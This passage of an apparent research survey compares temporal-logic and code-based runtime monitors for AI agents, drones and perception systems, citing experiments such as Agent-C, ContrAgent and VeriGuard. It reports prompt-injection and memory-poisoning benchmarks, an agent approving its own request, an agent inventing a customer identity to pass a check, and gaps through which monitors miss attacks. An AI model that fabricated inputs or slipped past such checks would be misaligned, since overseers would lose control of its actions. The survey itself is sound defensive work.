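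The model receives no new information while it generates the continuations, so the predictions can reveal that an agent plans to skip a check, but not how the agent will react to an unexpected reply from a tool.

### Formulas that read tool calls directly

A monitor does not need a labeller when every relevant action is a tool call. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote formulas that refer directly to the name, arguments and result of each call. They tested seven models on procedures of up to 50 calls, using artificial tools that perform simple arithmetic. For each task, a program generated a reference run and derived the rules from it.

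All seven models did worst on rules about the overall order of calls. Four of them show how little this had to do with getting the right answer:

| Model | Passed checks on order | Passed checks on number of calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 98% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 93% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 89% | 43% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always reached the right answer but rarely followed the prescribed order. Elkoussy and Perez think many failures come from shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure requires one after another. These shortcuts could be dangerous in a hospital but may be harmless with arithmetic tools, and rules derived from a single reference run can't distinguish the two cases. Hayes and Jones saw the same problem in executable specifications, which can turn one acceptable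 way of doing something into a requirement.

Another of their formulas checks whether an answer rests on evidence. In a separate test, agents answered questions about where to find functions in 16 code repositories. The rule was

*for every name e in the answer, e appears in the result of some tool call*

An agent that refuses to answer mentions no names, so it satisfies the formula vacuously. When the larger models were prompted to answer only from evidence, most of the extra runs that satisfied the formula were refusals.

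Elkoussy and Perez compared the formula with a language-model judge that read the whole trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, only slightly more than expected by chance. The formula accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, so independent verdicts at those rates would agree about 75% of the time.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that satisfying the formula is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. If so, the formula would have accepted every answer the judge accepted, and agreement would have been 85.5%. The actual figure was lower. This implies that the judge accepted some answers, about 4% of all traces, that the formula rejected, so at least one of the two missed something the other detected.

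### Where the errors enter

Computing the verdict from the labelled events caused very little trouble. On STAC, Kekatos and colleagues ran the same events through MonPoly, DejaVu, the formally verified VeriMon and their own Python program. All four flagged the same 347 chains. Since they all received the same labels, any labelling mistake would have affected all four.

Better labels don't necessarily make a rule more useful. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the word-list classes of the 54 tools with their hand-made labels, detection on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the share of harmless runs flagged also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%. The monitor detected more risky actions, including more that users had asked for. The rule needed a record of what users had permitted, which no labeller could recover from these runs.

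Alamdari and colleagues' experiments could not have exposed a problem like this, because their correct answers came from the formulas. The experiments can show that a labeller mislabelled an action or that a judge got the order of actions wrong. Testing whether a rule separates harmful behaviour from ordinary work requires an independent record of what went wrong, such as AgentDojo's labels for successful attacks.

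All four monitors caught the same attacks on STAC, although three evaluated a temporal formula with a general algorithm and the fourth was ordinary code for the same rule. With the same events and a rule this simple, the choice between a declarative and an executable specification did not affect which attacks they caught.

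## Experiments that block an agent's actions while it runs

When a monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent may correct its plan, give up, or try the same thing another way. Recordings can't show which it will do, so researchers have to enforce rules on working agents. They have to measure both how many forbidden actions still take effect and how many tasks the agents still complete, because a monitor that blocked everything would do perfectly on the first measure.

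### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language whose rules run directly. Each rule names an event, a condition to check when the event occurs, and a response. This one is for an agent that controls a robot arm:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

Suppose a user tells the agent to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent plans five actions: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, and pour. The rule doesn't apply to the first four. Before the fifth, AgentSpec calls `is_into_wettable_object`, a function with a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. A laptop isn't on the list, so the function returns false, the `!` ("not") turns this into true, and AgentSpec stops the agent. Other rules require the user's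 permission, substitute another action, or have the language model reconsider.

AgentSpec has no operators such as "once" or "until". Its check functions receive the user's request and the run so far, so a rule can depend on an earlier approval, but someone has to write Python code to find that approval.

Wang and colleagues tested the robot agent on ten categories of dangerous instructions. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed was 58.6% without rules and 54.3% with them. In eight driving scenarios that had led to traffic violations, the vehicle obeyed the law in every run with rules.

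The results for an agent that writes and runs Python were less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues gave it 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports detection in over 90% of cases, which fits these counts if we exclude two categories where the agent's programs lacked the flaw that the instructions asked for. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 of them, about one in six, run because they were harmless.

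#### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules and check functions. For the code and robot agents, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

| Agent | Result with o1's rules | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Code | stopped 87% of risky programs | protected only the system files named in the examples |
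| Robot | precision 96%, recall 71% | banned all pouring, including watering plants |
| Driving | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios | limited speed in bad weather only in the fast lane |

Precision is the share of blocked cases that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules blocked. The paper also describes the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, but that would be recall. At 71% recall, o1's rules missed more than a quarter of the dangerous robot tasks, partly because a rule about misplacing lighted candles never checked whether the robot was holding one.

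These mistakes are about what counts as dangerous, and they would be just as easy to make in a temporal formula. But an executable rule makes them easy to test, for example by running the pouring rule with a houseplant as the target.

### Guard code with a proof

A program and a declarative specification can also be checked against each other. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both. The program is a Python function that allows or refuses an action. The specification consists of preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. A verification tool called Nagini then tries to prove that the function's result meets the postconditions whenever the preconditions hold.

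One request in VeriGuard's prompts is that the agent must not send emails to addresses outside the company. Suppose the model writes this function:

```python
def policy(arguments):
    if arguments["recipients"][0].endswith("@ourfirm.example"):
        return True, "company address"
    return False, "outside address"
```

The postcondition might be "the first returned value is true only if every recipient has a company address". The proof fails because the function checks only the first recipient, so it would allow an email that lists a colleague first and an outsider second. VeriGuard passes the error back to the model, which revises the code and tries again.

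The proof compares two texts written by the same model, so if the model forgets about copied-in recipients in both, the proof succeeds and the email goes out. The Dagstuhl group had the same worry about specifications that come from the same way of thinking as the code. Miculicich and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on a user confirming that the constraints match the request. It also depends on a labelling function, which uses a second language model call to extract the recipients from the agent's text at runtime.

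#### What the proof adds

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents with hidden instructions, corrupted memories and planted triggers. VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate on four models from 50–64% to zero. When they added its stages one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so this benchmark can't be used to measure how much safety formal verification adds.

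A simpler defence, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, but its agents completed fewer tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 40%, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. Much of this gap may come from what happens after a refusal. Miculicich and colleagues tried five responses with the same guard code:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
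|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain it and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the violation raised completion by almost 19 percentage points, and no attack got through as long as the system also blocked the call. How a system responds to a violation is independent of its specification language, so comparing two systems that differ in both doesn't show which language is better.

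VeriGuard made the right decision in every case on a test of access to hospital databases, while hard-coded rules from an earlier study were right in 81% of cases. Both were executable, so the difference came from how accurately each expressed the policy.

### Temporal constraints translated into logic

With Agent-C, the author of a rule no longer writes the checking procedure. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested it on τ-bench's simulated shop and airline. The shop's policy requires an agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. In shortened form, their rule for looking up an order is

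```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
  output(f) == state(owner(o))
)
```

An agent may fetch an order only if an earlier search by email found a customer and that customer owns the order. `output(f)` is the result of the search, and `state(...)` looks up the order's owner in the shop's database.

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic: for every step *t* at which the agent fetches an order, there is an earlier step *s* at which the search returned that order's owner. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and passes the trace and the rule to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Z3 looks for a way to complete the run that satisfies the rule. If none exists, Agent-C discards the call.

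In one test case, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera:

| Step | Proposed call | Earlier search that found the owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order_details` | none | discard |
| 2 | `find_user_id_by_email` | not required | allow |
| 3 | `get_order_details` | step 2 | allow |

The discarded call never enters the trace, so the call at step 3 can go ahead. Agent-C can therefore block a bad request and still allow later calls.

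Agent-C also intervenes earlier than the other systems. A language model writes a tool call piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations. If Agent-C has access to the probabilities of these continuations, it can delete the offending call and make the model write a different one. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal all the probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to request a whole new response. After a fixed number of failures, it inserts a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

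#### The 100% result and its conditions

Kamath and colleagues used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules, so this is one of the few tests of both styles on the same requirements.

| Model and enforcement | Shop: obeyed policy | Shop: obeyed and completed | Airline: obeyed policy | Airline: obeyed and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
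| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

The Agent-C evaluation added 17 tasks per domain in which a user tries to get the agent to break the rules. In the shop domain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29% of these cases without enforcement and in none with Agent-C.

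The 100% follows from how Agent-C works. It releases a call only when Z3 confirms that the extended trace can still satisfy the rules, and Kamath and colleagues prove that no other call can get through. Several conditions limit what this means in practice:

- The functions that read the database must be correct, and nothing else may change the data during the check.
- The proof that a whole run complies covers runs that end normally. A run can also end in an error state with a required action still missing.
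- For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records consent in the trace. Nothing in its description prevents the agent from calling it without asking, much like the medical-evacuation agent that approved its own request.
- The formulas must match the policy. The identification rule above accepts only a search by email, although the policy also allows a name and postcode. Another formula lets a refund go to any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", while the policy requires an existing gift card. Unless the refund tool checks this too, someone else's card would pass.

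The AgentSpec comparison doesn't show which style is better either. Kamath and colleagues report that the AgentSpec version failed to enforce identification and the limits on flight cancellations, and they argue that AgentSpec can't refer to data held by the tools. But AgentSpec's check functions are ordinary code with access to the run so far. A function that searched for an earlier identification and looked up the order's owner should reach the same decision as the formula. In the test, one team's AgentSpec rules missed cases that its logical rules caught, which may reflect how easy the rules are to write more than what each language can enforce.

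Agent-C was also slower. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 333 seconds without enforcement, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. Wang and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per AgentSpec check, so the checks alone can hardly explain the 76 seconds AgentSpec added. Most of the extra time probably comes from agents retrying after a refusal or continuing conversations they would otherwise have cut short.

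### Contracts in temporal logic

ContrAgent is closest to the declarative specifications described earlier. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each rule as a contract with two LTL formulas for finite traces. The first states what the agent may assume about its surroundings, such as receiving valid authorisations, and the second states what it must then do.

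One of their examples requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits each refund to $42. In LTL, the agent's part is

*(not refund until approved) and always (refund implies amount ≤ 42)*

ContrAgent checks the formula by progression. After the approval, only the second half of the formula is left to check. If the agent then proposes a refund of $50, the remaining formula becomes false, so ContrAgent refuses the call and restores the formula from before the attempt. A $40 refund can still go ahead. When ContrAgent refuses a call, it sends the agent a short message that can include the step the agent has to take first.

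Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. Each domain has a written procedure that permits some requests and forbids others.

| Method, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
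| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The agent with the procedure in its prompt refused many requests it should have granted, especially under long procedures. With ten or more constraints, it completed 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent stayed at 77% or above. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, blocked 45% of forbidden tasks when it had the procedure in its prompt, but still blocked 98% under ContrAgent.

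SOPBench suits this method well because its procedures already come as trees of explicit conditions, with little vague English to interpret. Xiao and colleagues compiled these conditions into contracts but did not compare them with a hand-written monitor. The experiment shows the benefit of taking the decision away from a language model, but Python code that checked the same conditions would also take the decision away from the model.

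Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent against prompt injection only by replaying recordings from AgentDojo. Its contracts would have cut the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, while wrongly stopping 0.8% of harmless tasks. Unlike Kekatos and colleagues' general rules, these contracts relied on a record of what users had permitted, which Xiao and colleagues built from each task's legitimate recipients and targets in AgentDojo's reference solutions. An operator would need another source for this information. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call, such as those that only distracted the agent from its task.

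### A formula and a program side by side

In the experiment with the mislabelled secret, Ferrando ran a temporal formula and a hand-written Python monitor on the same workflow, separately and together. The formula, which Reelay evaluates, combines the incident-response rule, with its six-step limit on approvals and three-step limit on checkpoints, and a ban on reports labelled as secret. The Python monitor compares a report's destination with a list of permitted addresses and searches the report's text for `INTERNAL_API_KEY=`.

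A script, not a language model, chose every action. It followed seven paths with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe:

| Unsafe request | Temporal monitor | Python report monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fix without approval | blocked | missed |
| Fix with an approval seven steps old | blocked | missed |
| Report to a forbidden destination | missed | blocked |
| Report with a secret, correctly labelled (two requests) | blocked | blocked |
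| Report with a secret, labelled as harmless | missed | blocked |

Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they let none through. No configuration blocked any of the 28 safe requests.

The Python monitor missed the two fixes because it received only reports and had no record of approvals. The temporal monitor received neither the destination nor the text of a report, so it missed the forbidden destination and the secret that Ferrando had deliberately mislabelled.

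The results therefore depend on what each monitor could observe, not on whether it was written as a formula or as code. A Python monitor with two counters could have checked the approvals and checkpoints, and a formula with a label for forbidden destinations could have stopped the third request. The mislabelled secret is the best evidence for using two monitors, because the second one read the text and didn't depend on the faulty label. The second monitor would have helped just as much if both had been Python programs.

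Ferrando also connected the temporal monitor to a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and ran four scenarios once each. The monitor blocked the three unsafe requests and allowed the safe workflow. Single runs show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how often a model would attempt something unsafe.

#### The cost of the framework

Ferrando measured the framework's cost with monitors that return an answer immediately, so the figures leave out Reelay's own computation:

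| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Minimal LangGraph workflow, no framework | 0.22 ms |
| Same workflow with the framework installed | 0.92 ms |
| Same workflow with one monitor | 1.33 ms |
| One guarded tool call, no monitors | 0.30 ms |
| One guarded tool call, one monitor | 0.57 ms |
| One guarded tool call, eight monitors | 1.17 ms |

The workflow became six times slower only because it did very little work to begin with. The second monitor added only about 0.06 milliseconds per tool call, so speed is a weak reason to write every requirement in one language.

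### Blocked actions and safely completed tasks

An agent can stop breaking rules and still fail to do its job. Dantas and colleagues cite an extreme example from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), in which a safety check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes, but *The Verifier Tax* points to a more specific cause.

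Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small open models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. In the strictest setup, the same language model planned the next step, proposed an action, and checked the action against the written policy. The check used no formula or hand-written rule. If an action failed the check, the agent could try again. After three refusals at the same step, the system let the last proposal through, though this happened in under 1.5% of runs.

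Afterwards, a separate audit program searched each run for violations:

| Model and domain | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, with checker | Completed with a violation, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |

The rate of safe completion was just as low without the checker, so the checker didn't cause it. Adding the checker mostly failed to raise the rate and took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

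The 94% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of runs. In one run without a checker, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with postcode 12345, the shop's software accepted this, and the agent changed the address. τ-bench counted the task as a success because the database ended up in the right state.

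Nearly all of the model's successes in the shop involved a violation like this, and the checker let most of them pass. It intervened in at most 157 of the 345 shop runs where it had the policy rules, so many runs must have contained an invented identifier that it never flagged. The 94% therefore can't be a share of all the violations that the audit counted.

A temporal formula could have missed the false identity too. Take the rule

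*always (change_order implies once identified)*

The agent did make a successful identification call before it changed the order, so the rule holds. What went wrong was that the agent made up the name and the postcode. Sah and colleagues propose a programmatic check that every identifier in a tool call has appeared earlier in the session. If we also count identifiers that the customer supplied, the rule is

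*for every identifier v, always (uses(v) implies once supplied(v))*

This has the same form as the rule about known payees, and a Python set would do the same job. Either version must record who supplied each value, or the agent could mention an invented name in its own message and then use it.

A refusal by the checker made little difference on its own to whether agents completed their tasks. Across both models and domains, agents succeeded in 18.7% of runs in which the checker refused something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither problem. Sah and colleagues also blame poor recovery, because agents rarely completed a task after a refusal, but agents rarely completed tasks without a refusal either. Raising the limit on conversation length barely helped GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, so the limit doesn't explain its failures there.

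Other experiments had much better results. On the same two τ-bench domains, the even smaller Qwen3-8B completed about 40% of tasks under Agent-C without breaking its rules, and ContrAgent barely reduced task completion on SOPBench. These figures aren't directly comparable with Sah and colleagues'. Kamath and colleagues used a much stronger model to play the customer, and their identification rule accepts any email address that leads to the right account, even one the agent guessed. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating and note that nobody has independently replicated it.

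Even with a better rule, the agent would still have to ask the customer for real details and explain why it needs them when a gate rejects "John Doe". In one airline run, the checker rejected an agent's request to change a booking, and the agent apologised, asked for identification, and completed the task safely.

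## Case reports from perception systems, aircraft and commercial agent platforms

Engineers also use specifications to monitor video software, aircraft and commercial agents. Their reports show that a kind of monitor can be built and run, and often explain why its builders chose it. The reports can't show whether formulas or code lead to fewer mistakes, because the teams didn't build each monitor in both styles and count the errors.

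### A car that vanishes for one frame

An object detector is a neural network that draws a labelled box around each object it recognises in an image. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) ran one on traffic video and noticed that the boxes around cars flickered. A car might have a box in one frame, none in the next, and then a box again. Real cars rarely disappear and reappear that quickly, so a monitor can treat the gap as a likely mistake even if nobody has labelled the video.

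Kang and colleagues write such checks as "model assertions", which are ordinary Python functions over a model's recent inputs and outputs. Here is a simplified one, in which each frame is the set of objects detected in it:

```python
def flicker(frames):
    gaps = 0
    for first, second, third in zip(frames, frames[1:], frames[2:]):
        gaps += len((first & third) - second)
    return gaps
```

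The function counts objects that are in the first and third of three successive frames but not in the second. The same requirement as a formula is

*for every object i, always not (seen(i) and previous (not seen(i) and previous seen(i)))*

Suppose the detector finds cars A and B in frame 1, only B in frame 2, and only A in frame 3. Both versions report A at frame 3, when it reappears. They can't report it at frame 2 because it might have driven out of the picture, and they don't report B at frame 3 for the same reason. The rule is therefore useful for finding errors but comes too late for a vehicle that has to decide at frame 2 whether to brake.

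Researchers have designed special logics for requirements like this. *PerceMon* (2021) explains that in older logics over numerical signals, an engineer can encode the properties of each object as separate signals, but only for a fixed number of objects. A street scene can contain any number. Timed quality temporal logic is designed for the output of perception software, and lets a formula "freeze" one frame and compare it with others at a stated distance in time. In that style, the flicker rule becomes

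*at every frame x, for every object i in frame x: if i is in frame x + 2, then i is in frame x + 1*

An extension called spatio-temporal quality logic adds the boxes themselves, so formulas can describe how they overlap. This would suit another of Kang and colleagues' checks, which flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. Someone writing that check in Python has to write or import a function that computes the overlap.

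In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues developed a related logic because they considered frame-by-frame accuracy an inadequate test of a vehicle's vision. They found that some formulas work as sanity checks without human labels, and identified a part of the logic that a monitor can check offline in polynomial time. They studied what the logic can express and how hard it is to monitor, whereas Kang and colleagues measured how often an alarm was right.

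### What the Python checks caught

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions for four applications and inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each:

| What the assertion flags | Lines of code | Lines with shared helpers | Alarms caused by a model error (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TV presenter's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 7 | 39 | 50 |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 23 | 50 | 50 |
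| An object vanishes briefly | 18 | 60 | 48 |
| An object appears briefly | 18 | 35 | 44 |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 14 | 28 | 50 |
| Camera and laser scanner disagree | 11 | 28 | 49 |

These alarms were far more reliable than those from the rules for Python and Java libraries, partly because Kang and colleagues wrote each assertion for a fault that they or the software's users already knew about. The TV footage also came from segments known to be problematic. Even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, and the figures don't measure how many errors the assertions missed.

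A monitor that looks only for uncertain predictions would have missed some of the errors the assertions caught. In the traffic video, the assertions found incorrect boxes with higher confidence scores than about 94% of the detector's other boxes.

The alarms also helped improve the detector. When a car's box vanished briefly, the software estimated it from neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained the detector without any new human labels on 1,000 frames, most of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its accuracy score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

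The project began with arbitrary Python functions, but many assertions fitted a simpler form. The developer supplies a function that identifies each object, a function that lists the attributes that should stay the same, and a time limit. The library generates the checks from these. Four of the six assertions use this form, including the flicker check. These four are declarative in the sense that the library supplies the checking procedure, even though they are written in Python.

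Most of the remaining code for the flicker check decides which boxes belong to the same car. A check written as a temporal formula would need this labelling function too. The matching of boxes between frames had gone wrong in the two flicker alarms and six brief-appearance alarms that weren't the detector's fault.

The observation function can rule out a check entirely. Kang and colleagues didn't use the flicker assertion on a set of driving recordings with only two frames per second, because a car can actually leave view in the half second between frames.

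### From structured English to flight software

Someone has to approve a monitor before it flies on an aircraft, which affects the choice of language. NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a stream language. Its compiler turns the stream equations into C, which is common in flight software.

An engineer can start from something even closer to ordinary prose. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a chain of tools for ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous unmanned aircraft. A tool called FRET turns requirements in structured English into past-time LTL, a prototype called Ogma turns the formulas into Copilot, and Copilot's compiler produces the C code. Here is how an invented requirement might look at each stage, in simplified form:

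| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Structured English | whenever autopilot is requested, the vehicle shall have a GPS signal |
| Temporal formula | *always (autopilot_requested implies gps_signal)* |
| Copilot | `trigger "alert" (autopilot_requested && not gps_signal) []` |
| C | `if (autopilot_requested && !gps_signal) alert();` |

Ogma also generates a program that collects the necessary data from the flight software and handles any violations. New requirements for a flight mean generating new monitors and reinstalling the whole system before take-off. To avoid this, the project suggested preparing common monitors in advance and setting only their parameters for each flight.

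NASA's Langley Research Center has flown Copilot monitors on drones, as Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. The monitors tracked the vehicle's status to warn of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The report does not say whether they raised any warnings in flight, so it shows that the monitors could run on board but not how effective they would be.

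Some rules for aircraft are almost entirely arithmetic. Scott and colleagues also wrote a specification that checks whether a drone is staying "well clear" of other aircraft. Suppose another aircraft is 1,000 metres ahead and 100 metres to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 50 metres per second. The two will be closest in 20 seconds, when they are 100 metres apart. If the limits are 200 metres and 35 seconds, they are already breaking the horizontal part of the rule, although they are still about a kilometre apart. The monitor raises an alarm if they are also too close in height or soon will be.

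The well-clear rule needs square roots and division but not the temporal operators "always" or "until", so it suits a stream language better than plain LTL.

### Why certification favours a readable specification

In safety-critical systems, every piece of deployed code needs an argument that convinces a human auditor. Scott and colleagues divide the argument for a monitor into validation, which checks whether the specification expresses the intended requirement, and verification, which checks whether the C code implements the specification.

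In one Copilot example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18 degrees. In Copilot, the average is one short equation that an auditor can compare with the requirement. The C version keeps the five temperatures in an array, with a counter that marks the oldest one and returns to the start after the fifth. If a programmer had written only the C code, the auditor would have to work out the rule from it while also checking that it handles the array and counter correctly.

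Generated code separates these tasks only if the generator is right. Scott and colleagues therefore built CopilotVerifier, which produces a separate proof for each monitor that its C code matches its specification:

1. It proves that the numbers in the C program's memory match the specification's initial values.
2. It assumes that the two match at some arbitrary step and proves that they still match after the next input, whatever that input is.
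3. It proves that both raise the same alarms, with the same data, at every step.

By induction, the match then holds for a flight of any length. For the thermostat, this takes 5 small proofs about the start and 44 about a single step, and a solver finds them all automatically.

Testing the verifier on Copilot's own examples exposed several bugs in the compiler, including memory errors. In one bug, the C code for the sign function returned 1 for zero, while the specification language defined the result as 0. An auditor who had read only the specification would have approved a monitor that behaved differently from it.

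An error in the paper shows why people want a machine to check such details. For a program that adds 42 to a 32-bit number *x*, the paper gives the condition for avoiding overflow as *x* < 2,147,483,616, but the addition already overflows at *x* = 2,147,483,606.

Copilot specifications may depend only on a limited stretch of the past, so the generated C code needs a fixed amount of memory and no loops. This restriction helps make the code simple enough for step-by-step proofs, although Hayes and Jones objected to restricting a specification language for the sake of execution.

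The proof still leaves some things to trust:

- The C compiler has to translate the verified code correctly.
- By default, the verifier doesn't calculate with floating-point numbers. It only checks that the specification and the C code apply the same operations in the same order.
- The program that responds to an alarm must not interfere with the monitor's memory.

For the Langley drones, Scott and colleagues combined the proof with randomised tests. These provided evidence that the monitors would not crash and would use only limited time and memory.

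Auditors also have to understand the evidence. DO-333, a guidance document for aviation software, explains how formal methods can contribute to certification, but Scott and colleagues say there are few successful examples in safety-critical practice. Their tool can attach a plain description to each proof step, and they are still working out a form that auditors will accept. Their work explains why certification favours readable specifications and traceable code, but doesn't yet show that using them makes approval quicker or cheaper.

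#### Monitors in German unmanned aircraft

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a similar approach with stream languages. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes adding monitors written in LOLA to ARTIS, DLR's family of unmanned research aircraft. One benefit was that engineers could reuse a formalised property in every phase of testing and then in operation. But the monitor shared its hardware with the flight control software, so it could have affected the aircraft if it used too much computing power.

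For the same aircraft, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues compiled specifications in the newer language RTLola into a monitor for an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits (*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, 2020). Before compiling a specification, their software checks it for consistency and works out what resources the monitor will need. Both steps are much easier with a restricted specification language than with arbitrary code.

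A project with Volocopter, a company that develops electric aircraft, later used RTLola monitors in a test flight. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the rules came from aviation safety standards and the company's internal requirements. The monitor sent its verdicts to the remote pilot's ground station and didn't intervene in the flight. The researchers see automatic responses as a possible next step.

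Two translation layers sit between the aircraft and the monitor, one for incoming data and one for outgoing verdicts. When the aircraft's software changes, engineers can adjust these layers and leave the specification mostly alone. This is a practical reason to keep the observation function separate from the rule, because every change to a safety-critical component in aviation means more work.

### Amazon's policies for agents

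The AgentCore service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) places a gateway between an AI agent and its tools, and the gateway checks each call against the customer's declarative policies. AWS announced a preview of the policy feature in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) and the full release in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers can describe a rule in ordinary language and have the service convert it into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language.

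On its security blog, AWS gives two reasons for this design. Putting the check outside both the model and the application code creates a single checkpoint that the model can't bypass, as long as all tool calls go through the gateway. The policies also have to be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour for the approach to scale.

A short example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows that even a very simple policy needs checking. The requirement is that only John may process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. In shortened form, the policy is

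```
permit (principal, action == process_refund, resource)
when { username == "John" && amount < 500 };
```

The policy rejects a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. The error is harmless here because it makes the gateway too strict, and writing `<=` fixes it. But the example doesn't match the sentence above it, even though it has only one number and no temporal operators.

#### Whether a policy can refer to history

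A standard Cedar policy in AgentCore can't refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists only the current call's arguments and the caller's identity as context a policy can use, though another AWS page also mentions the current time. A policy can therefore limit the size of one refund but can't require an earlier approval.

A developer can partly get around this by calculating the history outside the policy. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes a version of Cedar that also receives session details, such as the number of calls so far. Ordinary code counts the calls, and the policy compares the count with a limit.

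In summer 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds history to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that its temporal operators are built on part of MFOTL. AgentCore supports it, so its customers can now write temporal rules of the kind that researchers had tested on recorded runs. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour. In this report's notation, it is

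*transfer(a) implies once within 1 hour looked_up(a)*

It has the same form as Kekatos and colleagues' rule about known payees and a similar purpose, to stop an agent from paying an account it has made up. It wouldn't stop a transfer to an attacker whose account the agent can look up first.

#### One approval and two transfers

Another of AWS's examples makes each approval valid for a single transfer, which the first formula for the incident-response agent failed to do. Without its time limit, the rule is

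*transfer_requested implies (not transfer_completed since approved)*

This works if the agent makes one call at a time. If it requests a second transfer before the first has finished, no transfer has been completed since the approval, and the rule permits both. A stricter rule counts requests:

*transfer_requested implies previous (not transfer_requested since approved)*

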